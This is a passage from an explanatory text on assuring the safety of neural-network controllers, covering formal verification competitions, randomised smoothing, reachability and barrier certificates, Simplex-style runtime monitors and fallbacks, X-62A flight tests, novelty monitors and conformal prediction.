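Before 2017, specialised tools could verify only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

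Certification of earlier versions had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad input between the ones tested. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and looked for inputs that would violate them. They proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two sets of situations with an intruder directly ahead. They also proved that one network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

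The program also found a fault. One property required that, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network either repeat that advice or report that the conflict is clear. After about 11 hours, the program found an input for which the network does neither.

With 300 units, case-splitting could require 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) cases. The program often had to split only about a tenth of the units before the bounds settled the others. Even so, proving one property on 41 networks took 110 hours in total, and the program ran out of time on four more. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become very slow on some networks.

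### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, including those on which the 2017 program had run out of time. Each program had up to 116 seconds per case. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound. It needed about two seconds for many of the ACAS Xu cases, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

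| Networks | Weights | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

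Except for ACAS Xu, most of these cases test whether the network keeps the right label after a slight change to the image. Some of the VGG-16 cases allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values. Several benchmarks exclude easy cases, so the table doesn't show how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary photograph.

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers have about two thousand times fewer weights than VGG-16, but they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose. Proofs of this kind are far out of reach for the transformers behind today's language models, which have billions of weights. The traffic sign result is more worrying because two of the three networks label more than 95% of ordinary German test signs correctly, yet the winner proved no properties of them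 and found counterexamples in most cases.

The most useful figure for a customer is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the radius alters the label. It is much lower than the results on RobustBench. With changes of up to 8/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10, the best network in the competition's set had an ordinary accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 35%. The RobustBench leader had an ordinary accuracy of 94% and an accuracy of 74% under attack.

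This gap comes mainly from training, not from weak verifiers. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of that network's test images, so the network's true robust accuracy can't be much above 37%. The developers used *certified training*, which computes bounds like those in the hand example while it adjusts the weights, and so favours weights for which the bounds stay tight. Those weights evidently classify images less accurately. With a smaller radius of 2/255, the loss of accuracy is smaller, and one network reached an ordinary accuracy of 84% and a certified accuracy of 66%.

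Verifiers, like other programs, contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer; the winner gave only one. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong or unsupported answers, even though two researchers had built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

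Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but the computer in the aircraft rounds every result. A network proved to satisfy a property by a tiny margin may therefore violate it in flight. Engineers can usually guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

### Adding noise to prove more

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee for a network of any size, because it runs the network without analysing its weights. It makes many copies of an image and adds independent random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of each copy. The network labels the copies, and the smoothed classifier outputs the most common label.

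Suppose the network answers "pedestrian" for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

*r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

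The proof considers the worst possible network. An attacker who moves the image by a distance *d* also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. Among all "pedestrian" regions that contain a share *p* of the original cloud, the one that contains the least of the moved cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even that region contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ) of the moved cloud, which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *r*.

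Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "pedestrian", *p* is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.9. This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can give at that confidence. A graphics card that classifies 3,000 images a second would need 33 seconds to classify the copies, and a car's camera takes about a thousand new images in that time.

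The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The attack on the linear classifier in the previous section changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, a distance of 1, so a radius of 1.16 would have stopped it. That radius also covers turning any one pixel from black to white, but not two, because changing two gives a distance of √2, or about 1.41.

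Many harmless changes are much larger. Brightening the whole picture by 2% of the range is a distance of 2, and putting a black sticker of five by five pixels on a white surface is a distance of 5. If a pedestrian 50 pixels tall moves one pixel sideways, about 100 pixels along the pedestrian's two edges may change by half the range, also a distance of 5. In a colour image with 150,528 values, a radius of 1.16 allows all the values to change together by only 0.003 each, less than one brightness step on an ordinary screen.

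The method also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if it is wrong. If the smoothed classifier misses a pedestrian in the original picture, it misses him in all the nearby ones too. Noise with a standard deviation of half the range from black to white makes pictures hard to read, so a larger σ normally lowers accuracy.

### From one output to a whole journey

Where a car ends up depends on many network outputs in a row. *Reachability analysis* extends bound propagation to a closed loop. The program starts with a set of possible states, such as positions and speeds, and bounds the network's output for all of them. It then uses the equations of motion to bound every state that the system could reach before the network acts again. It repeats this for each step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time those steps cover.

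*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for such tools. One task involves an adaptive cruise control in which a network with five layers of 20 units sets the car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The car starts at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which then brakes at about two metres per second squared. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the starting speed.

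All four tools proved this in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Each proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds within the stated ranges, which no number of test drives could do. But the task is easy, because by the same equations a car that held its speed would still have a gap of about 67 metres after five seconds. That car would break the rule after about 6.6 seconds, but the proof covers only the first five. Anyone relying on such a proof should therefore check how much driving time it covers.

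Proofs that cover many steps are hard because each step's bounds include some states that the system can't reach, and the next step has to start from all of them. If every step widened the set by just 5%, the set would be more than 11 times as wide after 50 steps. On a spacecraft-docking task, simulations looked stable, but the computed set grew so fast that no tool finished the proof. Dividing the starting set into pieces helps but takes time. One tool verified a small drone in 58 minutes by dividing its starting positions and speeds into 1,024 pieces.

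Training can also make the proof easier. In one task, the developers trained two versions of a network that steers a robot around an obstacle, one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states at once. A tool called CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

These proofs can rule out the exponential error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues warned of, at least in a particular system for a few seconds. But the competition's networks have at most a thousand units and 12 inputs, which makes them vastly smaller than a policy that steers by camera. The lists of solved and unsolved tasks also hardly changed between 2025 and 2026.

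*Barrier certificates* can remove the time limit. A certificate is a function *B* of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- *B* is zero or negative in every starting state.
- *B* is positive in every unsafe state.
- If *B* is zero or negative now, it will be zero or negative after the next step.

A system that meets all three conditions can never reach an unsafe state. For example, let *x* be a car's distance in metres from the middle of its lane, positive to the right. At each step the policy moves the car sideways by *u*(*x*), and wind moves it by up to 0.05 metres either way. The car starts within half a metre of the middle, and anything beyond one metre is unsafe. The function *B*(*x*) = |*x*| − 0.5 meets the first two conditions. For the third, a verifier has to prove that |*x* + *u*(*x*)| is at most 0.45 whenever |*x*| is at most 0.5. A policy that halves the distance at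 each step passes, because |*x* + *u*(*x*)| is never more than 0.25. A policy that overcorrects, so that the car ends up equally far out on the other side, fails because the value can reach 0.5.

The verifier examines only one step, but the result holds for a drive of any length. The difficulty is finding a suitable *B*, so researchers now train a second network to serve as the certificate and then verify both together. VNN-COMP had 12 cases of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables, and three verifiers settled all of them. Six certificates were valid and six were not, which shows why a trained certificate needs a proof before anyone relies on it. (Engineers can also evaluate a certificate while the system runs, as a monitor.)

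On a related task, two verifiers settled all 80 cases, which tested whether a network keeps a simulated drone stable. To make this feasible, the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore hold for the approximation, and someone still has to measure how much it differs from a real drone with a worn propeller.

### No formula for a pedestrian

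The pedestrian classifier must answer "pedestrian" whenever the picture shows one. To prove that it does, a verifier needs a formula for the set of pictures that show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, which would make the network largely unnecessary. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that people use learning partly because they can't program the function directly, and that they can't write its specification for the same reason. They conclude that existing methods do not deliver provable guarantees for safety-critical systems that use learning.

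ACAS Xu avoided this problem because its inputs were already distances, angles and speeds. Other equipment had to detect the intruder, and the proofs assume that its measurements are correct.

Researchers who verify image classifiers prove only that small changes to a picture that a person has labelled don't alter the network's classification. Such a proof covers infinitely many pictures, but all of them are nearly identical to the labelled one. Two unrelated grey photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, with a typical difference of 0.3 per pixel, are about 30 apart. Regions with a radius of 1.16 around each training photograph therefore leave out almost all the pictures between them, including one of a child in a carnival costume.

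Engineers can also get a formula wrong even when the inputs are simple. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which they report a result. Reviewers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the property.

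A closed-loop task in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe has a similar weakness. A network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the tools check whether the aircraft stays more than 100 feet above or below an intruding aircraft. Assuming the least favourable pilot responses the task allows, the tools proved that it does for the slowest of four initial descent rates and found violations for the other three. But the formula checks only height, and only during a ten-second period that ends 15 seconds before the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. A violation is therefore a warning sign, and the aircraft may still pass safely.

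### Modelling the camera

One reply is to include the camera in the proof. Researchers train a second network, a *generator*, to draw what the camera would see in a given situation, and attach it to the network they want to verify. The combined network takes a short list of numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels. A formula can then define the set of pictures of a vehicle 20 metres ahead as everything the generator draws when its distance input is 20.

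In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator draws a picture from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and verifiers try to prove that the estimate stays close to the true value or find a counterexample. The largest combined network has 68 million weights. Of 21 cases, the winner proved eight and found counterexamples in 12. In another benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using generated camera images, and nine verifiers settled all 60 cases.

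This solves part of the problem, since the proof now concerns distances and positions, as a safety requirement should. But it covers only pictures the generator can produce. The taxiing model uses two numbers to represent everything in the environment that might vary, and it can't produce a fire engine on the taxiway if its training pictures never contained one. Nobody can prove that a generator matches a real camera, so engineers have to compare the two on samples, and the result again depends on the mix of inputs. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because the generator may have produced something no camera would record.

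A camera model based on geometry is more trustworthy. For the MetaRoom benchmark, researchers scanned rooms in three dimensions and calculated how the picture changes as the camera moves. The best verifiers proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. However, the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. In the robot experiments by Fei and colleagues, the smaller camera changes were turns of two degrees. Covering two degrees around one axis, for one object in one room, would take 4,000 adjacent intervals, each extending 0.00025 degrees either way.

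### Proving the rest of the system

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a different approach that doesn't try to prove the large network correct. They point out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, while a vision network works with pixels. They propose that the network output an explicit description of the scene, with its uncertainty, under a *contract*. A contract states the conditions in which the component should work and the requirements its output should then meet, for example that a pedestrian's reported position is within half a metre of the true one. Engineers can then try to prove that the planning and braking software is safe whenever the contract holds.

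This seems the most practical use of proofs in a car, because the part that needs the proof has few inputs and a clear specification. However, the evidence for the contract is statistical. Bensalem and colleagues likewise recommend statistical guarantees for the learned parts. These guarantees depend on how often each input occurs in actual use.

Small failure rates in a contract also add up. If the contract holds at each step with a probability of 99% and a braking manoeuvre takes 50 steps, then without assuming that the steps are independent, the engineer can guarantee only a probability of at least 50% that the contract holds throughout. Limiting the chance of a breach to one in a billion per manoeuvre by this method would require a network that breaks the contract at no more than one step in 50 billion, and nobody can prove that a network meets that limit.

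## Confining a network with monitors and fallbacks

*Runtime assurance* lets a short program, such as one that applies the brakes, overrule a neural network while the system operates. Engineers can prove a good deal about such a program, whereas nobody can prove that a large vision network always detects pedestrians. The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

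A Simplex system repeats four steps, usually many times a second:

1. The unproved network reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. A decision module works out which states (positions and speeds, for example) that action could lead to before the next check.
3. If all those states lie inside the *safety envelope*, the action goes ahead. The envelope is the set of states from which a simple backup controller can still guarantee a safe outcome, under stated assumptions.
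4. If any of them lies outside, the backup controller acts instead.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write the main condition for an emergency-braking system as EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, which means that if the car starts emergency braking anywhere in the envelope *S*, it stays in *S*. The car then always stays in *S*, because it starts there and, at each check, either the module has confirmed that the next state is inside or emergency braking keeps it there. This argument doesn't depend on how the network chooses actions, so it would hold even if the network chose them at random.

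In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) list what engineers must show for such a design. The monitor must detect trouble and switch to the backup in time, and the backup must be able to handle whatever state it receives. Neither the network nor the monitor must be able to make the backup fail. If all three programs share a computer, for instance, a network that uses up the memory could stop the backup from running.

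### A braking envelope

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the command and slow it by 6 m/s². It needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

to stop, so it is inside the envelope if the nearest obstacle is at least that far ahead.

The module has to intervene slightly earlier, because the car also covers distance during the network's next action. If the module checks ten times a second and the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car will travel 1.5 metres before the next check and then need almost 26.9 metres to stop. The module must therefore block this action whenever the obstacle is closer than 28.4 metres.

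The guarantee depends on the assumed numbers. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 45 metres to stop. If the module still assumes 6 m/s² and triggers braking 26.25 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h.

A bigger problem is that the distance to the obstacle comes from the car's perception. If the network doesn't report a pedestrian, the module measures the distance to whatever lies behind him, perhaps 80 metres away, and lets the car accelerate. If the network first reports him at 20 metres, the car brakes at once and still hits him at 8.7 m/s. In both cases the module behaves as its designers proved it would. Simplex therefore protects well against bad choices of action, but only once perception has reported the obstacle.

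One remedy is to give the backup its own simple detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose detector combines a laser scanner with a conventional algorithm that groups nearby laser points into objects. Under stated conditions, this detector provably finds every object at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm.

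This also gives a safe top speed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The detector then finds every object half a metre tall within 30 metres, and a car with the brakes above can stop in that distance from 16.2 m/s. It is certain to find objects 30 centimetres tall only within 10 metres, which limits the car to 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h. The proof also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a child running into the road.

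### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best operating record for this approach comes from a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, an obstacle that doesn't move and is well mapped. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or become disoriented, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times normal gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) classes it as a Simplex design, with a human pilot in place of the unproved network.

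Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16s had 34 crashes of the kind the system is designed to prevent, which killed 24 people. Nobody can be sure that all 12 aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt in some cases. One student pilot, for example, was unconscious and heading for the ground when the system began the recovery.

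The U.S. Air Force also requires that the system activate only when it has to, so it waits until the last moment. This is feasible because the position of the ground is known so precisely. Avoiding other aircraft is harder. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said that mid-air collisions caused about 24% of F-16 losses, and that a system to prevent those as well had succeeded in flight tests in 2017. It had not entered service, because the aircraft lacked a suitable radio link for sharing their positions.

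The Air Force has used a similar safeguard around learned policies on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for experiments. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, a system from the 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The designers did not change this system when they installed neural networks in 2022. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the networks "completely unproven robots" but rated every test flight as low risk.

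In 2023, learned policies flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, coming within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The safety pilots never had to switch the policy off during the dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the 21 flights came before the dogfights, and the pilots didn't have to take over during those flights either.

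The 21 flights are weak evidence that the policies were safe on their own. A policy that needed rescuing on one flight in ten would have about an 11% chance of completing 21 flights without a rescue. The policies also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same one. Neither Kohler nor the magazine reports how often the automatic trips fired. The flights are better evidence that confining the policies worked. AFRL says the safety trips allowed engineers to fly a policy, revise it and fly it again within hours. If the safety argument had depended on the network, each revision would have needed a new argument.

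A sudden handover is disruptive, so newer designs change the commands gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that keeps simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. From this it calculates a margin *h*, which reaches zero when the turn would only just keep the aircraft within its limits. It then sends the controls the mixture

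(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β*h*) for a positive *h*,

where β sets how sharply the backup takes over. Far from any limit, λ is nearly zero and the pilot notices nothing. At the edge it reaches 1.

In September 2024 a human pilot in the X-62A tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the software passed all 14 tests. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the software's model of them. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits, and the software began to intervene when the aircraft was still fairly far above the altitude floor.

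The evidence for this kind of filter around a learned policy is more limited. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested one around a neural network, but in a simulation of the X-62A. In April 2026 the real aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts of an airborne target in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel programme tested new rules to keep autonomous aircraft within set limits, but does not say how well the rules worked.

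### Letting the two channels cooperate

Perception Simplex can respond to an object that the network missed only by bringing the car to a full stop. It also can't determine whether the object is in the car's own lane, so it stops for things the car would have passed safely. Bansal and colleagues try to reduce these stops by letting the network and the safety channel exchange information.

The safety channel may use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an object in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores objects further away. It can also report to the network's planner which constraint a proposed action breaks, so the planner can look for a better action before the channel overrides it.

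Safety standards normally forbid a safeguard from relying on unproved outputs, since an error could then disable the component meant to catch it. Bansal and colleagues let the safety channel use only outputs that neither feed into the network's obstacle detector nor depend on it, such as the lane estimate. If the detector alone fails, the lane estimate is still correct and the safety channel still works. They exclude outputs that feed into the detector because one fault could then make both channels miss an obstacle.

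The lane-sharing half was tested in a driving simulator, with ten runs per design and a parked obstacle hidden from the network. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone hit it every time, while both safety designs always stopped. When it was in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the older design finished the route once and the cooperative one seven times. In a separate test with a hidden obstacle in the car's lane, a planner that received the constraints found a way around it in 29 of 39 runs.

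That is a large gain in usefulness, but the extra information has a price when both parts of the network fail. Suppose a wrong lane estimate causes an accident with probability *f*₁, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one with probability *f*₂, and a wrong lane estimate misleads the safety channel with probability *f*₃. If both failures happen at once, the older design has an accident with probability *f*₁, and the cooperative design with probability *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃. With values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, that is 20% against 36%. (The network alone would have an accident 60% of the time.)

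Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from the guarantee, which is fair, since the older design didn't cover it either. But in their system, one network produces both the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser scanner, so low sun could spoil both even though neither output uses the other.

### When layers fail together

Suppose the pedestrian classifier is wrong on 3% of images and a monitor misses one in 1,000 of its errors. If the two fail independently, an error goes undetected on 0.03 × 0.001 of images, or 3 × 10⁻⁵. Such shared causes can raise that rate.

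Now suppose that 1% of the network's errors have a cause, such as heavy snow, that always defeats the monitor too. The combined rate becomes

0.03 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁴,

which is 11 times higher. Improving the monitor so that it misses only one in a million of the other errors barely helps, because the rate stays at 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. Adding a third layer that also misses one in 1,000 reduces the rate a thousandfold if snow doesn't affect it, and by only about a tenth if snow always defeats it as well. So engineers usually gain more from a layer that works differently, such as radar beside a camera, than from a better copy of what they have.

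That 1% is hard to measure. A test on 10,000 photographs produces about 300 network errors. Even if the monitor catches all 300, its true miss rate could still be 1%, because a monitor that misses 1% of errors would catch all 300 about 5% of the time.

Different designs can also have the same faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two teams that train separate networks on the same public photographs have even more in common. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes the same concern in nuclear plants, where a software fault common to identical copies can disable all of them at once.

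### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A braking envelope can't protect a pedestrian whom every detector misses, but a monitor might at least flag that the image is unlike the training data. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence, the highest probability it assigns, is low. But a network can be confidently wrong about something it has never seen, and Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that builds systems with outside checks, object that this confidence "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging".

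Some other monitors measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images. Others check whether several trained networks disagree. In a closed loop, a monitor can also predict the next observation and raise an alarm if the actual one differs too much.

How well these detectors work depends mostly on how strange the input is. OpenOOD, a public benchmark, scores detectors by how often they rate a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. In its 2023 edition, with ImageNet as the familiar data, one of the best methods scored about 96% on images very unlike ImageNet, but only about 78% on new categories that resemble the old ones. Later methods did somewhat better on the harder images, and the child in a carnival costume is probably closer to those.

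Even a good monitor is difficult to use when the events it detects are rare, because most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. If a camera records 108,000 images an hour and one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the monitor will raise about ten correct alarms and 1,080 false ones every hour. A car that braked for each alarm would brake about every three seconds. Requiring ten alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but a car moving at 15 m/s would travel another five metres before reacting. A milder response, such as slowing down a little, makes false alarms less disruptive.

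Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a network's errors, because networks mislabel some ordinary pictures. It would also flag many unfamiliar pictures that the network labels correctly.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a monitor a threshold with a guarantee. It turns the network's single answer into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

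The company takes 999 labelled photographs that it didn't use in training. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right label, so higher scores mean worse predictions. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990 as its threshold. For a new photograph, the set contains every label whose own score is no higher than the threshold. If the set contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the car should treat the result as a warning.

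If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any position among the 1,000. It is therefore among the lowest 990 with probability 99%, and in that case the set contains the right label. This proof assumes nothing about the network, only that the 1,000 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them was equally likely.

A bad network gets the same guarantee by giving vaguer answers. The pedestrian classifier is wrong on about 30 of the 999 photographs, but the threshold may exclude the right label on only nine. The threshold must therefore be loose enough to keep the right label on the other 21 or so, even though the network scored the wrong label higher. Sets with both labels will then be common. A monitor that always returned both labels would have perfect coverage but would give no information about the photograph.

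Like held-out accuracy, the 99% is an average over all conditions. If 95% of cases occur by day, and the sets contain the right label 99.9% of the time then, they may contain it only 82% of the time at night. The company can set a separate threshold for night or any other condition, but only if it has thought of that condition and has enough examples of it. A 99% guarantee takes at least 99 examples for each condition, and guaranteeing an error rate of one in a billion would take at least 999,999,999.

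Driving also breaks the assumption of exchangeability, because it is a closed loop and successive camera images are nearly identical.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021 that adapts to distribution shift. It uses a changing error level α, and after each prediction it sets

new α = old α + γ × (0.01 − *e*),

where *e* is 1 if the set missed the right label and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers α, which makes the next sets wider. With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.01, the average miss rate over *T* predictions is always within 100/*T* of 1%, for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary picks. Over 100,000 images, or just under an hour of driving, that is between 0.9% and 1.1%.

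This is impressive, but it guarantees only a long-run average, not safety at any particular moment. After an easy stretch of road, α may have risen to 0.3. The sets could then miss a pedestrian on about 30 images in a row before they widen. That takes one second, in which the car travels 15 metres. The method also needs the right answer after each prediction. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but a car gets no correction for a pedestrian it failed to detect.

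### Checking a certificate while the system runs

Monitors can also check whether an assumption behind a safety proof has failed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for barrier certificates in systems with random disturbances. In this version, the certificate *B* is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of *B*. But if engineers learned *B* from simulations, the certificate may not be valid for a real robot on a floor that differs from the simulated one.

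The monitor works like a gambler betting that the certificate is wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each step, multiplies the stake by 1 + λ × (rise in *B*), where λ is the size of the bet. If the certificate is valid, the stake can't grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 100 to 1%. The monitor therefore raises an alarm at 100. The 1% limit holds even though the monitor checks after every step of a run, whereas an ordinary statistical test with a 1% error rate would give many more false alarms if repeated that often.

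Suppose *B* starts at 0.1 and never falls by more than 0.05 in a step, and the monitor uses λ = 10. If *B* rises by 0.03 at every step, the stake grows by 30% each time and passes 100 after 18 steps, when *B* is 0.64. If *B* alternately rises and falls by 0.03, the stake shrinks. But if *B* jumps straight from 0.1 to 1, the stake only reaches 10, so the system is already in danger and the monitor hasn't raised an alarm. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it only limits false alarms.

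Cao and colleagues also combined such monitors with a fixed intervention on a learned robot policy, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. Evaluating the certificate and the monitor took only 0.43 milliseconds per step, so speed is not the obstacle. But the monitor needs accurate measurements of the system's state, so the problem of perception remains.

### When stopping isn't safe

These alarms are useful only if the system can then do something safe. Winther and Fredriksen point to nuclear reactors, which can shut down, and railway signals, which can turn red. In such systems, a network that often sets off the safeguard causes delays and lost production, which they count as a problem of reliability, not safety. They extend the idea to cars, with simple collision avoidance based on radar or laser scanners as the safeguard.

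That distinction doesn't hold in traffic. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² for a plastic bag while another car follows 15 metres behind at the same 15 m/s. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster than the first is moving. Rueß and Burton note that emergency braking can cause severe harm if the system carries it out wrongly. Robotaxis have stopped where they shouldn't, and have also driven on when they should have stopped.

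Pulling over is often better than stopping in the lane, but the backup controller then has to find a free space and check for cyclists, which requires much of the perception it was supposed to do without. Handing over to a person works on the X-62A because a trained pilot is on board and ready. Rueß and Burton argue that conventional safety engineering relies on such a responsible operator, and that increasingly autonomous systems remove this basis. An aircraft without a pilot can't simply stop, so its fallback must keep it flying and eventually land it.

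Caution also reduces performance. Suppose the envelope allows for any pedestrian stepping off the pavement at any moment. To be able to stop for someone five metres ahead, the car with the brakes described above must pass every pedestrian at no more than 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h. Few customers would accept that, and human drivers don't do it. Designers therefore assume that pedestrians behave reasonably, which permits normal speeds but means the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out from between parked cars.

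Winther and Fredriksen observe that the monitor also limits the network, because it rejects even an excellent manoeuvre that doesn't fit its rules. Improving the backup helps, since a car that can brake harder or detect obstacles from further away has a larger envelope. Even if each refusal is safe at the time, a series of them can still lead to a bad outcome. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its route with its remaining budget. A delivery van that fails this check delivers its parcel late, but a drone that keeps turning away from obstacles until its battery is nearly empty may have nowhere safe to land.

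## How much testing a safety claim needs, and how safety cases fill the gap

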